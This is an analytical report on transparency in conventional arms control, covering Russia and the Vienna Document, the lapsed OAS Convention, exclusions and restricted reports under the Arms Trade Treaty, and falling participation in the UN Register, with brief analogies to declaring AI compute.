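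In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine. Under the Vienna Document, a state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting. Ukraine asked for an explanation, but Russia replied that it had no obligation to give one, although Rosa-Hernández adds that it accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, near the Ukrainian border. According to Glod, Sweden and Estonia also sent personnel to the Voronezh area, and they found no evidence that Russia was bringing in stores, equipment or vehicles. Such a finding covers one area for two days, so it could not have shown what Russia would do there ten months later.

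### The winter of the invasion

In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Latvia asked to inspect the exercise to find out whether it was large enough that Russia was required to give notice of it. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and then stopped hosting visits altogether. Latvia's defence ministry said that the pandemic had not prevented Russia from carrying out large military manoeuvres.

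The excuse was convenient partly because many other states had stopped hosting inspections in 2020 for the same stated reason. A refusal that would have been alarming in 2019 was therefore more ambiguous in 2022, although few of the other states that refused were massing troops on a neighbour's border.

Russia offered reassurances before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ankur Narayan, a British diplomat at the OSCE, recounts the exchanges in a February 2026 speech, *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*. On 26 January 2022, Russia voluntarily briefed the other governments on its exercise in Belarus and said it was below the 9,000-troop threshold for notification. On 2 February, it dismissed talk of an invasion as "hysteria". The next day, NATO's secretary general said he expected 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus. When other states again used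 the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity, Russia stayed away from every required meeting.

The Vienna Document could not have stopped the invasion. Glod describes it as a tool against accidental conflict, which cannot prevent a determined state from attacking. Rosa-Hernández credits it with making it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up publicly. It let them put specific questions to Russia, and Russia's failure to answer went on record. But this added only a little to what they knew, since satellite photographs had shown the build-up for months and the American government was openly warning of an attack.

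### From stopped visits to missing data

The annual exchange of data continued for a while after the visits ended. In July 2022 Czechia suspended its duties towards Russia under the document. In August Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the document was still formally in force but had no practical prospects, because without trust its checks became a source of intelligence. In November Ukraine announced it would not take part in the next exchange. The OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 2/22* lists an "interpretative statement" by Ukraine alongside a decision on filing the data electronically. This statement was probably the announcement to which Russia later objected.

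Russia gave notice on 16 January 2023 that it would not supply its own data. It had stopped the visits in the weeks before the invasion, and Glod wrongly dates the refusal to supply data to the same period. In the notice, quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members*, Russia blamed the Czech and Ukrainian decisions and assumed that any data it shared would reach both countries.

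Nikolay Kobrinets, a Russian foreign ministry official, gave more reasons in an interview with the state news agency TASS that March. He said that 29 states had missed deadlines for certain notifications, that Bulgaria, Poland and France had not invited Russian officers to visit bases, and that the Netherlands had taken Russia off its mailing list. He also said that Western countries were using the document to gather intelligence for Ukraine's army. He added that Russia was not renouncing its obligations and that its next steps would depend on what the other states did.

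Russia turned Latvia away six months before Czechia suspended its duties and ten months before Ukraine's announcement, so those decisions cannot explain why Russia ended the visits. They might explain why it withheld its data in 2023.

Russia's fear of helping Ukraine is more reasonable, up to a point. No government at war wants to give its enemy a list of its units and their coordinates. Ukraine had an even stronger reason to withhold its own list, because Russia had far more long-range missiles. But the list gives peacetime locations, which are of little use for finding a brigade that has left for the front, and Russia's large air bases are visible in commercial satellite photographs. The strength and equipment of units that had stayed at home would have been more useful, because they would have helped Ukraine estimate Russia's remaining reserves. Rosa-Hernández suggests that Russia was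 also insecure about the state of its conventional forces.

Withholding data from selected governments did not reliably keep it from them. Czechia could stop sending its data to Russia, but Belarus still took part in the exchange and could pass the data on. Russia expected Ukraine's friends to pass on Russian data in the same way. Because the 57 recipients were divided into opposing camps, each side had to assume that the other would see everything it shared.

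### The position in 2026

According to Glod, 52 of the 57 governments shared their data on time in 2023, and some others sent theirs late. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan usually send nothing. The 91% on-time rate, though it would be excellent for any UN arms report, overstates how well the exchange is working, because Russia and Ukraine had both said they would not supply data that year. The governments that still take part are mostly NATO members and their partners, which have little reason to fear one another.

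The treaty that had capped the main conventional weapons in Europe has also stopped working. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, NATO members then suspended the treaty, and Belarus followed in 2024. Glod calls the Vienna Document the main surviving part of the system governments built at the end of the cold war.

Russia is unwilling to repair the Vienna Document on terms the other governments would accept. In 2025 Norway, which was chairing an informal OSCE working group, held talks in small groups that touched on modernising the document and its information exchange. Iulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation to the military talks in Vienna, rejected this approach in April 2026. In *Summing up the work of the Informal Working Group* (2026), she says that Russia will not recognise any understanding the small groups reach. She makes new measures conditional on the West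 giving up what Russia sees as an attempt to defeat it, and wants any talks to cover NATO's expansion too, but she does not reject arms control in principle. Since the OSCE decides by consensus, Russia can block any change to the document.

Britain still uses the OSCE's security forum to ask questions. In February 2026, Narayan asked Russia what it would do to make large military activities more transparent, and said that Britain was still waiting for answers to questions about airspace incidents in 2025.

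### What detail was worth

While relations were tolerable, the Vienna exchange let governments see where a neighbour's forces were and which units had its best weapons, and check a sample in person, none of which the Register made possible. Small countries without spy satellites gained the most. Officers from rival armies also met regularly, which may have mattered as much as the data.

The same details made the exchange harder to keep up in wartime. Knowing how many tanks Russia owns would help Ukraine very little, but a list of the units that have them, with their locations and strength, would help more. Governments that want declarations to last through a crisis therefore have a reason to make them less detailed, although less detailed declarations are also less reassuring. This trade-off would be harder to manage for a list of AI data centres, which cannot move when war threatens, as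 a brigade can.

Even so, the level of detail explains at most part of the collapse. If Russia had worried only about revealing unit locations, it could have offered national totals or kept answering questions about its exercises. In early 2022 Russia was preparing an attack, and almost any honest answer about the troops near Ukraine would have harmed its plans. Russia would also have refused a less detailed exchange, or made a false declaration.

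Former enemies can keep up a detailed exchange if they no longer expect to fight. The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 led to limits on heavy weapons in the region, along with data exchanges and inspections. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia took full responsibility for running the system in December 2014. Glod reports that they still exchange information and that their weapons remain below the limits. The four states had a settlement to protect, and outside powers wanted it to last.

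### The Inter-American Convention

The states of the Americas chose a treaty without inspections, the Inter-American Convention. The United States signed it in June 1999 and predicted, in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced, that the treaty would let democracies modernise their forces without causing suspicions that could start an arms race. The treaty came into force in November 2002.

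The Organization of American States' *Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions* (1999) sets two main duties. By 15 June each year, a party must report its weapons imports and exports for the previous calendar year, including the quantity, the type and the other country involved. It must also give notice of each new acquisition within 90 days of the weapon entering service, whether the weapon was imported or made domestically. Naming the model is optional in both the annual report and the notice.

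Because of the 90-day rule, reporting is much faster under the Convention than under the Register. If a party's shipyard built a frigate that entered service on 1 January 2025, the notice was due by 1 April. The Register report on the same ship was not due until 31 May 2026.

A party can give even earlier notice of weapons it builds itself. It may meet the 90-day duty by announcing that it has committed money to weapons due to enter service in the coming budget year. Its neighbours would then learn of the weapons before its forces had them, which is rare in arms reporting.

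Prototypes are exempt until the armed forces take them into service. The Convention uses the UN Register's original seven weapon categories and keeps the original size limits for artillery and warships, which the UN has since lowered. Its list changes only through a formal amendment, which two thirds of the parties present at a conference must approve and which binds only those that ratify it. An 82 mm mortar therefore falls within the UN Register's categories but not those of the OAS Convention.

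The OAS convention does not provide for inspections. Each year the OAS sends the parties the information that has been reported, along with a consolidated report, and the parties "may consult" on that information.

### A treaty without reports

By 2020, 17 of the 35 OAS members were parties to the Convention, according to Wezeman and colleagues. The United States, which spends far more on its armed forces than any other member and has the most to declare, had signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it had no duty to declare anything.

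The parties reported irregularly and then apparently stopped. The OAS web page *Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapon Acquisition*, which lists documents filed under the treaty, shows annual reports from seven countries in 2011, three in 2012 and none in 2013 or 2014. In 2013 five governments named an official as their contact for the Convention. Chile, Mexico and Brazil filed reports for 2014 in 2015, and the page lists none after that. Wezeman and Wezeman also found no public record of later reports, although the parties still received reminders every year, including in 2020. Some governments may have reported privately, but the OAS had published earlier reports.

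A party that imported no weapons and built none must still say so by 15 June, so the missing reports cannot mean that the parties had nothing to declare. Unless governments filed reports that the OAS has not made public, all of the parties have failed to meet a legal duty for about a decade. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report.

Nobody has established why reporting stopped. Fear of neighbours was weaker than in Europe, and several governments could reasonably have thought that their reports to the UN were enough. Some of the earlier record fits the idea that moderate rivalry encourages reporting. Chile and Peru, which were in court over their sea border from 2008 to 2014, both filed several reports in those years. But the OAS page lists no report from Venezuela, which was also a party and bought 24 Su-30 fighters and other major weapons from Russia between 2006 and the early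 2010s. Those purchases worried Colombia and the United States.

Legal force seems to have made little difference to reporting. The Vienna Document is only a political promise, but 52 governments met its deadline in 2023, a year for which there is no public sign of any report under the Convention. One likely reason is that failing to report is more awkward under the Vienna Document. Its participants exchange data at a fixed time each December, review each other's compliance at a yearly meeting, and expect a state that has sent nothing to explain why and say when it will. The Convention's parties held their first formal conference in December 2009, seven years after the treaty came into force.

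## Confidential reports and national security exclusions

A government may stop reporting altogether, as the parties to the Inter-American Convention apparently did. A government that still reports can withhold information in four ways: it can restrict who reads the report, omit an item and say so, omit it without saying so, or merge it with other items into a larger total.

The table applies each choice to the same case, in which a party to the Arms Trade Treaty has exported 20 tanks to country A and 30 to country B, and regards the sale to B as sensitive.

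| What the state does | What other parties read | What everyone else reads |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts the report | 20 to A, 30 to B | Only that a report exists |
| Leaves the sale out and says so | 20 to A, with a note that something is missing | The same |
| Leaves the sale out silently | 20 to A | The same |
| Merges the two sales | 50 to "multiple states" | The same |

Of the four choices, only leaving out exports without a note misleads readers. Someone who reads "20 to A" will conclude that the state exported 20 tanks, when it exported 50. The other three choices give readers less information, but nothing false.

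### What Article 13(3) allows

Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires parties to report each year, ends with the sentence "Reports may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information." It defines neither term, sets no limit on how much a party may exclude, and does not require parties to give a reason. The price one customer paid is clearly commercially sensitive, because the next customer could use it in bargaining. But a government could also stretch the wording to cover all its sales to an ally.

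The basis for restricted reports is a different sentence in the same article, which requires the treaty's secretariat to make reports available and distribute them to the parties. The sentence does not mention the public, so parties treat publication as optional. The reporting form covers exports and imports separately, which allowed Finland to publish its export data for 2023 while restricting access to its import data.

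The form also has a box that a state can tick to show it has withheld sensitive data. A marked-up draft of the Arms Trade Treaty (2021) reporting template included a request that states consider explaining "why and what kind of information was withheld". The current form contains only a request that they consider "providing more information on a voluntary basis", so a state can tick the box without adding anything.

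The reporting form for the UN Register of Conventional Arms has no box for indicating that a state has withheld data for national security reasons, although the state can write a remark. States also cannot restrict who reads their reports, because the UN publishes them all.

### How many reports are restricted

Restricted reports were rare when reporting under the treaty began, but they now make up nearly a third of the total. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation from the treaty's secretariat, shows that their share rose from 8% of reports for 2015 to 22% for 2018 and 35% for 2020. It has since stayed between 30% and 34%. The 2025 figure of 30% is based on the 70 reports received by late August 2026.

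The share of reports that are restricted shifts a little as late reports come in. UNIDIR counted 22 restricted reports among the 63 that states had filed for 2021 by 24 August 2022, or 35%. The secretariat's latest figure for 2021 is 34%. For 2024, Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, found 22 restricted reports among 72 as of October 2025, or 31%. The public could therefore read reports from only 50 of the 113 parties that owed one for 2024, or 44%.

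China and Barbados both restrict their reports, and a count of reports gives them equal weight. China is one of the world's largest arms exporters, so restricted reports could account for much more or much less than 30% of the trade that parties declare.

Some of a country's rivals can still read its restricted reports. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are parties to the treaty and can read China's. India and the United States are not, so they would have to get a copy from another government or rely on their own intelligence.

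States rarely explain why they restrict a report. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) cites a survey in which some gave their reasons, which were sensitive information, security, an obligation under another agreement, and error. The 2021 revision of the reporting form made errors easy by reversing the meaning of "no". That answer used to make a report public, because the question was whether the report was available only to other parties. The question is now whether the report may be made public, so "no" restricts it. An official who copied the previous year's answer onto the revised form would have reversed the country's policy without noticing. But such errors cannot explain the rise in restricted reports, because most of the rise came before the form changed.

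Security does not convincingly explain every restricted report. By August 2025, 42 states had restricted at least one treaty report, and the Stimson Center found that 19 of them had also filed a public report to the Register for the same year. Some of the 19 may have had a consistent policy, because the treaty requires data on small arms and the Register does not. A government that wanted to hide its purchases of rifles but not of tanks could reasonably restrict its treaty report and publish the other.

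Fifteen of the 42 states have only ever filed restricted reports. Another 17 have switched between public and restricted reports with no clear pattern, and the switches seem to reflect changes of staff more than changes in the threats these states face. Greece, for example, restricted its reports for 2017 to 2022 and then published the next two.

### What public reports leave out

Of the 50 states that published their reports for 2024, 15 acknowledged withholding something. Fourteen did so by ticking the box, and the Netherlands, which had used the Register's form, did so in written comments.

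States that tick the box can withhold very different amounts of information. Belgium and Poland both ticked it. Belgium withheld only the number of Sidewinder air-to-air missiles it had sent to Ukraine, and named both the missile and the recipient. Poland left out all its donations to Ukraine, along with its imports of "certain categories" of weapons, so a reader cannot tell whether it donated five vehicles or five hundred.

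The Netherlands, like Belgium, named the weapons it had sent to Ukraine but withheld the numbers. The weapons included F-16 fighters. The Netherlands had publicly promised 24 of these, so the omission mainly hid how many had arrived by the end of 2024, which Russia would have found useful to know.

States can also report the value of weapons instead of their number, which the treaty's form allows partly to protect sensitive data. Australia did this for armed drones it sent to Ukraine. Anyone who knows roughly what one drone costs can estimate how many were sent, so reporting the value reveals more than leaving the entry blank. For some of its other exports to Ukraine, Australia gave neither figure.

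A state that openly omits data can also leave a larger gap than it expects. Czechia left out its imports from other EU countries, saying those countries' export reports would show them. By October 2025, however, four of the other 26 EU members had not filed a report for 2024, and five had restricted access to theirs. The public could not use the treaty reports to find out what Czechia had bought from France, which had not filed, or from Slovakia, which had restricted its report.

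No one can tell from the reports alone how many items states left out without saying so. Outsiders sometimes find deliveries that neither the exporter nor the importer declared, as Wezeman and Wezeman did for 2019.

Merged figures are easier to find, but nobody seems to have published a full count of them. Stohl and Bramlett found that at least two of the 22 states that reported exporting major weapons in 2024 merged the figures for different recipients. Denmark listed the countries to which it had authorised exports of armoured vehicles, but not how many each could receive. Norway wrote "multiple states" for several of its exports, which also hides the recipients' names. At least six of the 35 states that reported small arms exports merged some of the recipients. The form also lets a state report all its small arms as one number, without separating pistols from assault rifles.

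The Arms Trade Treaty Monitor, an independent project that studies the reports, uses a wider test. It calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if the state publishes it, separates the types of weapon, names its trading partners, says whether the figures are licences or deliveries, and gives a number or value. Alexandra Marksteiner, a researcher on the project, said at the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026) that 26 parties met the standard for 2024. That was 23% of those required to report, compared with almost half for 2015.

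Not all of the other 77% merged their figures. Many filed nothing or restricted their reports, and a state can also fail by not saying whether it counted licences or deliveries. Control Arms (2026), the campaign group that runs the Monitor, found that more parties reported weapon types separately for 2024 than for 2023.

### Japan's missiles

Japan's reports to the Register are a good model of an open exclusion. They leave out missiles on grounds of national security, but other governments know which category is missing and why, and they can still use the figures for the other six.

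The reason is plausible, because a country at war uses up its missiles quickly, and a rival that knew Japan's stock could estimate how long Japan could keep fighting. A total for tanks or warships reveals less about that.

But the exclusion also disadvantages Japan's neighbours. In January 2024 Japan signed a deal for up to 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can reach China from Japanese territory. A Chinese official would probably care more about these than about anything else Japan imports. The deal was public, but the Register will not show how many missiles Japan has received.

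Japan is less clear in its report under the Arms Trade Treaty. The Government of Japan's *Annual Report on Exports and Imports of Conventional Arms* (2025) lists its imports for 2024 as no tanks, no warships and one combat aircraft, an F-35A, but has an unexplained dash for missiles. Japan is not among the 14 states that Stohl and Bramlett list as having ticked the box for withheld data. Readers who don't know Japan's practice at the Register could easily mistake the dash for a zero.

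Poor records probably don't explain why the missiles are missing, since the same report lists a single muzzle-loading gun, worth 315,000 yen (about $2,000), exported to the United States. Japan already explains their absence in one report, so it could copy the explanation into the other without harming its security.

### One withheld sale or nine

The main argument for exclusions is that they keep cautious states in the system. Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy conferences, notes that national security concerns are among the obstacles to reporting for some states. Poland, for example, could use an exclusion to withhold its wartime donations to Ukraine and still declare other exports. Otherwise it would have had to publish the donations during the war, break the treaty or file nothing.

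It is harder to say how many states would stop reporting if the treaty required them to publish everything. The eleven states that restricted their reports for 2024 and had never published one, including China and Brazil, are the most likely to stop. A state that files restricted reports at least keeps collecting the data and can publish later, as Finland and Greece did. Some states switch from public to restricted reports, as Slovakia did for 2024 after publishing eight in a row.

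The argument against exclusions is that nobody outside the government can judge how much is missing. Suppose two exporters each sell 500 armoured vehicles in a year, 50 to each of ten countries. One declares 450 vehicles, withholding a single sale because the buyer is at war. The other withholds nine sales and declares 50. Both tick the same box on the reporting form, which shows only that some data was withheld.

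If D is the number a state declares and w is the share of its exports that it withholds, its true total is

D / (1 − w)

Readers know D but not w. If they allow for anything up to 90%, the declaration of 450 could mean as many as 4,500 vehicles, and the declaration of 50 could mean 500. They would probably guess that the first state exports far more than the second, although the two export the same amount. (A declaration of computing power that left out classified systems would have the same problem.)

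The exclusion seems reasonable for an exporter that withholds one sale out of ten. The neighbours of the other nine buyers get accurate figures, and the exporter can meet its treaty obligations without endangering the tenth buyer. But Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty sets no limit on how much a state can withhold, so an exporter that leaves out most of its sales can cite it too, even though its report is nearly worthless.

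The national security exclusion can defeat the purpose of early warning even when a state uses it sparingly, because the sales that a government most wants to hide are often the ones that others most need to know about. A single hidden sale to a country preparing an invasion would matter more than nine hidden sales of vehicles for border patrols.

A small change to the form would make the two exporters easier to tell apart. Each state could say how many entries it had withheld, or whether they made up more than a tenth of its exports. Sweden already does something similar by marking the number, value or trading partner of particular transfers as "classified", which lets readers see roughly where the gaps are. A rival that already suspected a secret sale would take an extra withheld entry as confirmation, but this would reveal much less than reporting the sale itself.

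The exporter with nine sensitive sales could instead file a complete report and restrict it to the other parties. They would see all ten sales, but the public would not see any. If the aim is confidence between governments, this is better than a public report that omits nine of the ten sales.

Restricted reporting would work only if the state trusted the readers. The treaty has 118 parties, so a restricted report goes to 117 other governments, any of which could easily pass it on. A government might leave a very sensitive sale out of even a restricted report. Outside researchers cannot check how often this happens, because they cannot read the reports.

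### Who can review an exclusion

No international body has the power to inspect what a party has withheld, or to rule that the information was not sensitive. The secretariat answers officials' questions and helps them correct errors, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025), written for the treaty's eleventh yearly conference. But the secretariat works from what governments choose to send. Another party can raise a suspicious gap privately or at the conference. The two can take a dispute to arbitration only if both agree, so the state that claimed the exclusion can refuse an outside ruling.

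National parliaments have a better chance of learning what a government has omitted. The working group's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) describes how Norway's government sends parliament an annual paper on arms exports, which goes through public hearings, a committee and a full debate. France has a parliamentary body devoted to arms export policy. A Norwegian member of parliament could ask a minister which countries "multiple states" referred to, even if the answer had to stay secret.

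Parliamentary scrutiny depends on what ministers are willing to disclose. Transparency International Defence and Security, an anti-corruption group, told the working group in March 2026 that excessive secrecy and limited access to information often weaken parliamentary oversight. It called on governments to give parliaments detailed figures on licences, deliveries and refusals, with only "narrowly defined security exceptions".

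Even a well-informed parliament gives foreign governments only indirect reassurance. Its members may agree with ministers that a sale should stay secret, and they answer to their own voters, not to the buyer's neighbours. In a country whose parliament does not challenge the government, officials can exclude anything without having to justify it.

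## Who reports, who does not, and why

Only 75 of the UN's 193 members reported to the Register in 2025, according to UNODA. UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) puts the number that filed the UN spending report at 66. Inexperience explains little of this low participation. UNODA also says that 175 states have reported to the Register at least once, so about 100 of them did not report in 2025.

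### A steep fall and a partial recovery

Participation in the Register fell steeply after 2006, reached a low point in the late 2010s and has partly recovered since, although it is often said to be in steady decline.

| Year covered | States reporting to the Register | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | June 2020 |
| 2013 | 61 | June 2020 |
| 2017 | 52 | June 2020 |
| 2018 | 43 | December 2020 |
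| 2019 | 39 | December 2020 |
| 2021 | 65 | August 2026 |
| 2022 | 79 | August 2026 |
| 2023 | 72 | August 2026 |
| 2024 | 76 | August 2026 |
| 2025 | 72 | August 2026 |

The figures up to 2017 come from *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020). Wezeman and Wezeman counted the reports for 2018 and 2019. Nijs produced the later figures by adding the reports in the UN's online database to those that appear only on UNODA's website.

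Between 83 and 98 states reported each year in the 1990s. Reporting peaked at 124 states for 2001, about two thirds of the UN's members at the time. The number stayed at 113 or more for the next five years but had halved by 2013.

In December 2025 the General Assembly noted that participation had been higher for 2020–2024 than for 2016–2019. The table supports this but makes the improvement look too large, because the counts for 2018 and 2019 date from 2020, when some reports had not yet arrived or were missing from the UN's website. UNODA's figure for 2017 was 60, eight more than Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could find online. The recent figures of 72 to 79 are a fifth to a third higher than 60, but still far below the peak.

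The UN spending report never had as many participants, and it has lost a smaller share of them.

| Year covered | States filing the UN spending report | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 81 | 2011 |
| 2018 | 30 | December 2020 |
| 2019 | 43 | December 2020 |
| 2022 | 63 | 2024 |
| 2023 | 58 | February 2026 |
| 2024 | 66 | February 2026 |

UNODA gives the last three figures by filing year, and the table lists them under the year before. A few reports may cover an earlier year, since the UN asks each state for the latest year for which it has data.

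### Late reports and lost ones

The count for a given year can keep growing long after the deadline. For 2023, UNODA first announced 65 Register reports, which looked like a sharp drop from 74 the year before. By February 2026 it had raised the figure to 71, and Nijs counted 72 that August.

Arms Trade Treaty reports show how large the effect can be. In December 2020, Wezeman and Wezeman counted 56 treaty reports for 2019, while Nijs lists 75 in August 2026, a third more. If the Register's reports for 2019 grew by the same proportion, the true figure is about 52, not 39.

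Some reports reached the UN but did not appear on its website. In June 2020 Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could find no Register report for 2018 from either China or the United States, and suspected that both might have filed reports that were not public. SIPRI counted both as reporting for that year. Anyone relying on the website would have concluded that two of the world's largest military powers had stopped reporting. The spending archive had similar faults. At the end of 2020 it listed 41 reports for 2019, nine of which would not open, and omitted two others that the Secretary-General had already published.

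These faults may matter more from now on. UNODA's *National submissions to the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures (MilEx)* (2025) said that spending reports would appear both in the online database and in a yearly document from the Secretary-General. The equivalent notices for 2026 mention only the database and link the change to UN80, the UN's reform programme. Researchers used the yearly document to find reports that the database had lost. Without it, they may be unable to tell a lost report from one that a government never sent.

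### What the number of reports leaves out

A nil report, filed by a state with nothing to declare, adds as much to the number of reports as one that lists 500 tanks. Nil reports made up 53% of all reports to the Register for 2007, 23% for 2014 and 14% for 2018. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar conclude that, until the mid-2010s, most of the states that stopped reporting had nothing to declare, so the amount of data the Register published fell much less than the number of reports.

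Nil reports still have some value because they give neighbours an official statement that a state neither imported nor exported major weapons. For 2002, nine of the eleven South East Asian states reported, and six of them filed nil reports. For 2018, 2019 and 2020, only Singapore reported, so neighbours could no longer tell from the Register whether the other ten had bought nothing or had not disclosed their purchases.

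Two changes have made it easier for a state to appear in the count. Since 2016 a state has been able to file a rolling nil report, which covers three years. If the UN counts it in each of those years, one form adds three reports to the totals, which would have taken three forms in 2001. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can also tick a box that lets UNODA use their treaty report for the Register. Thirty-one parties ticked the box for 2021, the first year it appeared on the form, and 41 ticked it for 2025. As many as 41 of the 72 Register reports for 2025 could therefore have reached the UN this way. Some of these states would have reported anyway, but the box probably accounts for part of the recovery.

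The number of states that report is most misleading for military spending, because two countries account for so much of it. The 30 states that reported for 2018 accounted for 19% of world military spending. The 43 that reported for 2019 accounted for 29%, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. Neither the United States nor China was among them, and they accounted for about 38% and 14% of the world total in 2019. Reports from those two would have raised coverage to about 81%, while the other 148 members that did not report could have added at most 19 percentage points.

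Few states go beyond transfers in their reports to the Register. Of the 39 that reported for 2019, 15 declared their holdings, and only five of those also declared procurement through national production. China, France, India and Russia reported their transfers but neither their holdings nor their procurement through national production. The Register therefore had official production figures for that year from less than 3% of the UN's members.

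### Sellers report more than buyers

The largest exporters are much more likely to report than the largest importers. Most of the ten largest exporters reported for 2018, but SIPRI found reports from only three of the ten largest importers: Australia, China and South Korea. For 2019, eight of the ten largest exporters and three of the ten largest importers reported. The seven importers that did not report were Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Algeria, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan.

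UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the global arms trade by volume, thanks to reports from exporters. That coverage depends heavily on the United States, which accounted for about 37% of major arms exports in 2016–20. The United States did not report for 2019, the first year it had failed to do so. South Korea, which accounted for about 3% of exports, also failed to report for the first time that year. Without the two countries, exporters' reports could have covered at most about 60% of the trade. Importers' reports could have filled some of the gap, but Saudi Arabia, the largest buyer of American arms, did not report either.

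Neither the United States nor South Korea publicly explained why it had not reported by the end of 2020. The pandemic may have contributed, since the reports were due in May of that year. But both countries had often been late before and had still always reported by December, and the number of spending reports rose in 2020. South Korea also sent a report for 2019 to the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat on a very similar form. It could have sent a copy to the UN, as Australia and Britain did, so a lack of data or staff does not convincingly explain why it didn't report.

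### Asking governments why

In 2016 the General Assembly told UNODA to send every member a questionnaire on why states do not report to the Register, and 17 states replied. The 2019 expert group decided that this was too few to learn much from. UNODA sent the questionnaire out again in 2020, but the Secretary-General's report on the Register that year mentions no results. A similar questionnaire on the spending report drew 13 replies.

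The low response was predictable, because a ministry that ignores one UN form is likely to ignore a second one about its reasons for not reporting. The states that reply are therefore probably those with the fewest missed reports.

Expert groups have instead listed possible causes, including a lack of staff, reporting fatigue, security concerns, a lack of political will, and doubts about what the reports are for. The list is hard to act on because each cause calls for a different remedy. For example, training helps officials who don't know how to fill in the form, but not those whose minister has forbidden them to report. The participation figures offer some evidence on which causes matter most.

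### Too much work?

Officials tend to blame the workload. Those who spoke to Wezeman and colleagues for the South East Asian study said they had too little time between the UN's request, which usually comes in February, and the 31 May deadline (102 days in 2026). They also confirmed that staff take their knowledge with them when they change departments, so a new official may find no record of why the country reported in the past or why it stopped. Some said reporting had depended on the efforts of particular individuals.

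The short deadline explains late reports better than missing ones, because the UN accepts reports at any time. Staff turnover explains long gaps more convincingly. The officials said their governments had a structured, well-established process for reporting, but it had evidently fallen out of use. The Philippines had sent nothing since its report for 2008, and Malaysia had sent only one report for the years 2013 to 2022.

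Poorer countries report to the Register less often. Among the 49 poorest, the share reporting never exceeded 10% for any year from 2013 to 2018, and it was zero for three of those years. But reporting also fell among high-income states, which can afford the staff, from 69% for 2013 to 38% for 2018. In Europe it fell from 87% to 51%. Some of this decline may reflect reports missing from the website, but workload alone is unlikely to explain the rest.

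The spending report is a more direct test. SIPRI's 2022 guide to the form included example reports for most UN members, so an official could see where the figures should go. If filling in the form had been the main obstacle, the number of reports should have risen sharply. UN members submitted 63 reports in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 66 in 2025. Some officials may never have seen the guide, and those who had still needed to update the figures and get permission to send them. Even so, the result suggests that many governments did not report because nobody in charge cared whether they did.

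For 2019, 49 OSCE governments exchanged military budgets, while only 43 governments worldwide filed the UN report on military spending. The UN accepts reports in formats designed for other organisations, so at least six OSCE governments, and probably many more, did not file even though they had already prepared a document they could have sent.

### Is it worth reporting?

Some governments may see little use in the Register. The 2022 expert group, whose report Wezeman and colleagues cite, suggested that states may lack the will to continue reporting because the Register does not address their most pressing security needs. A country that faces armed gangs or rebels may have little interest in how many tanks its neighbours own.

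Reporting to a UN programme against the illegal trade in small arms, agreed in 2001, supports this explanation. The programme also asks governments for reports, usually every two years. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that the share of low-income states reporting to it rose from 30% in 2014 to 53% in 2018, while hardly any of them reported to the Register. In all, 120 states reported to the programme in 2018, and UNODA received 100 reports in 2024. Many poor countries can therefore complete a UN report on weapons when the subject matters to them. The comparison is inexact because the small arms report is due less often and deals largely with laws and procedures, which change less from year to year than arms deliveries.

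The Arms Trade Treaty may also have drawn some governments away from the Register. The number of states that reported their transfers to at least one of the Register, the treaty and a similar OSCE exchange stayed at 74 or 75 for each year from 2016 to 2018, while reports to the Register fell. Some governments apparently considered one report enough. But the treaty cannot explain the earlier and larger fall, because participation in the Register had already halved by 2013 and the first treaty reports covered 2015.

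### Objections to the Register's scope

Other governments object to what the Register covers. In 2025, 25 states abstained from the General Assembly's vote on its resolution on the Register. Egypt and other Arab states have long abstained on such resolutions, arguing that the Register should also cover nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. They consider its current coverage unfair because Israel makes many of its own weapons and, most analysts believe, has nuclear ones. Israel has reported its transfers for nearly every year since 1992, but those reports do not cover the weapons it makes for its own forces or any nuclear weapons it has.

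This objection fits the pattern of non-reporting, since five of the seven large importers that did not report for 2019 are Arab states. It is hard to know how much the objection influences their decisions. A government that dislikes disclosure for other reasons could find the argument convenient, and Jordan reported its imports for 2001, when the Register also excluded nuclear weapons.

Others object to widening the Register, though they may still support it as it stands. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it was sceptical of expansion, but also called the Register one of the key mechanisms for transparency. Resolution 80/28, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December, nevertheless adapts the Register's scope in line with recommendations from that year. Including nuclear weapons might satisfy some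 Arab governments, but it would almost certainly drive away nuclear-armed states.

### Fear of rivals

Governments with dangerous neighbours have a reason to keep their weapons secret. SIPRI (2019) found that participation in the Register was particularly low in regions with international tensions and conflict. The spending reports for 2019 show a similar pattern, with 29 from Europe, two from the Middle East and one from Africa.

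An importer can keep a deal out of the Register by not reporting it, though only if the seller also leaves it out. Russia has never reported any exports to Algeria or Egypt, according to Wezeman and colleagues, although other Russian official sources mention them. In 2019 Russia delivered an estimated 12 combat aircraft and 12 attack helicopters to Egypt, and neither government declared them to the Register.

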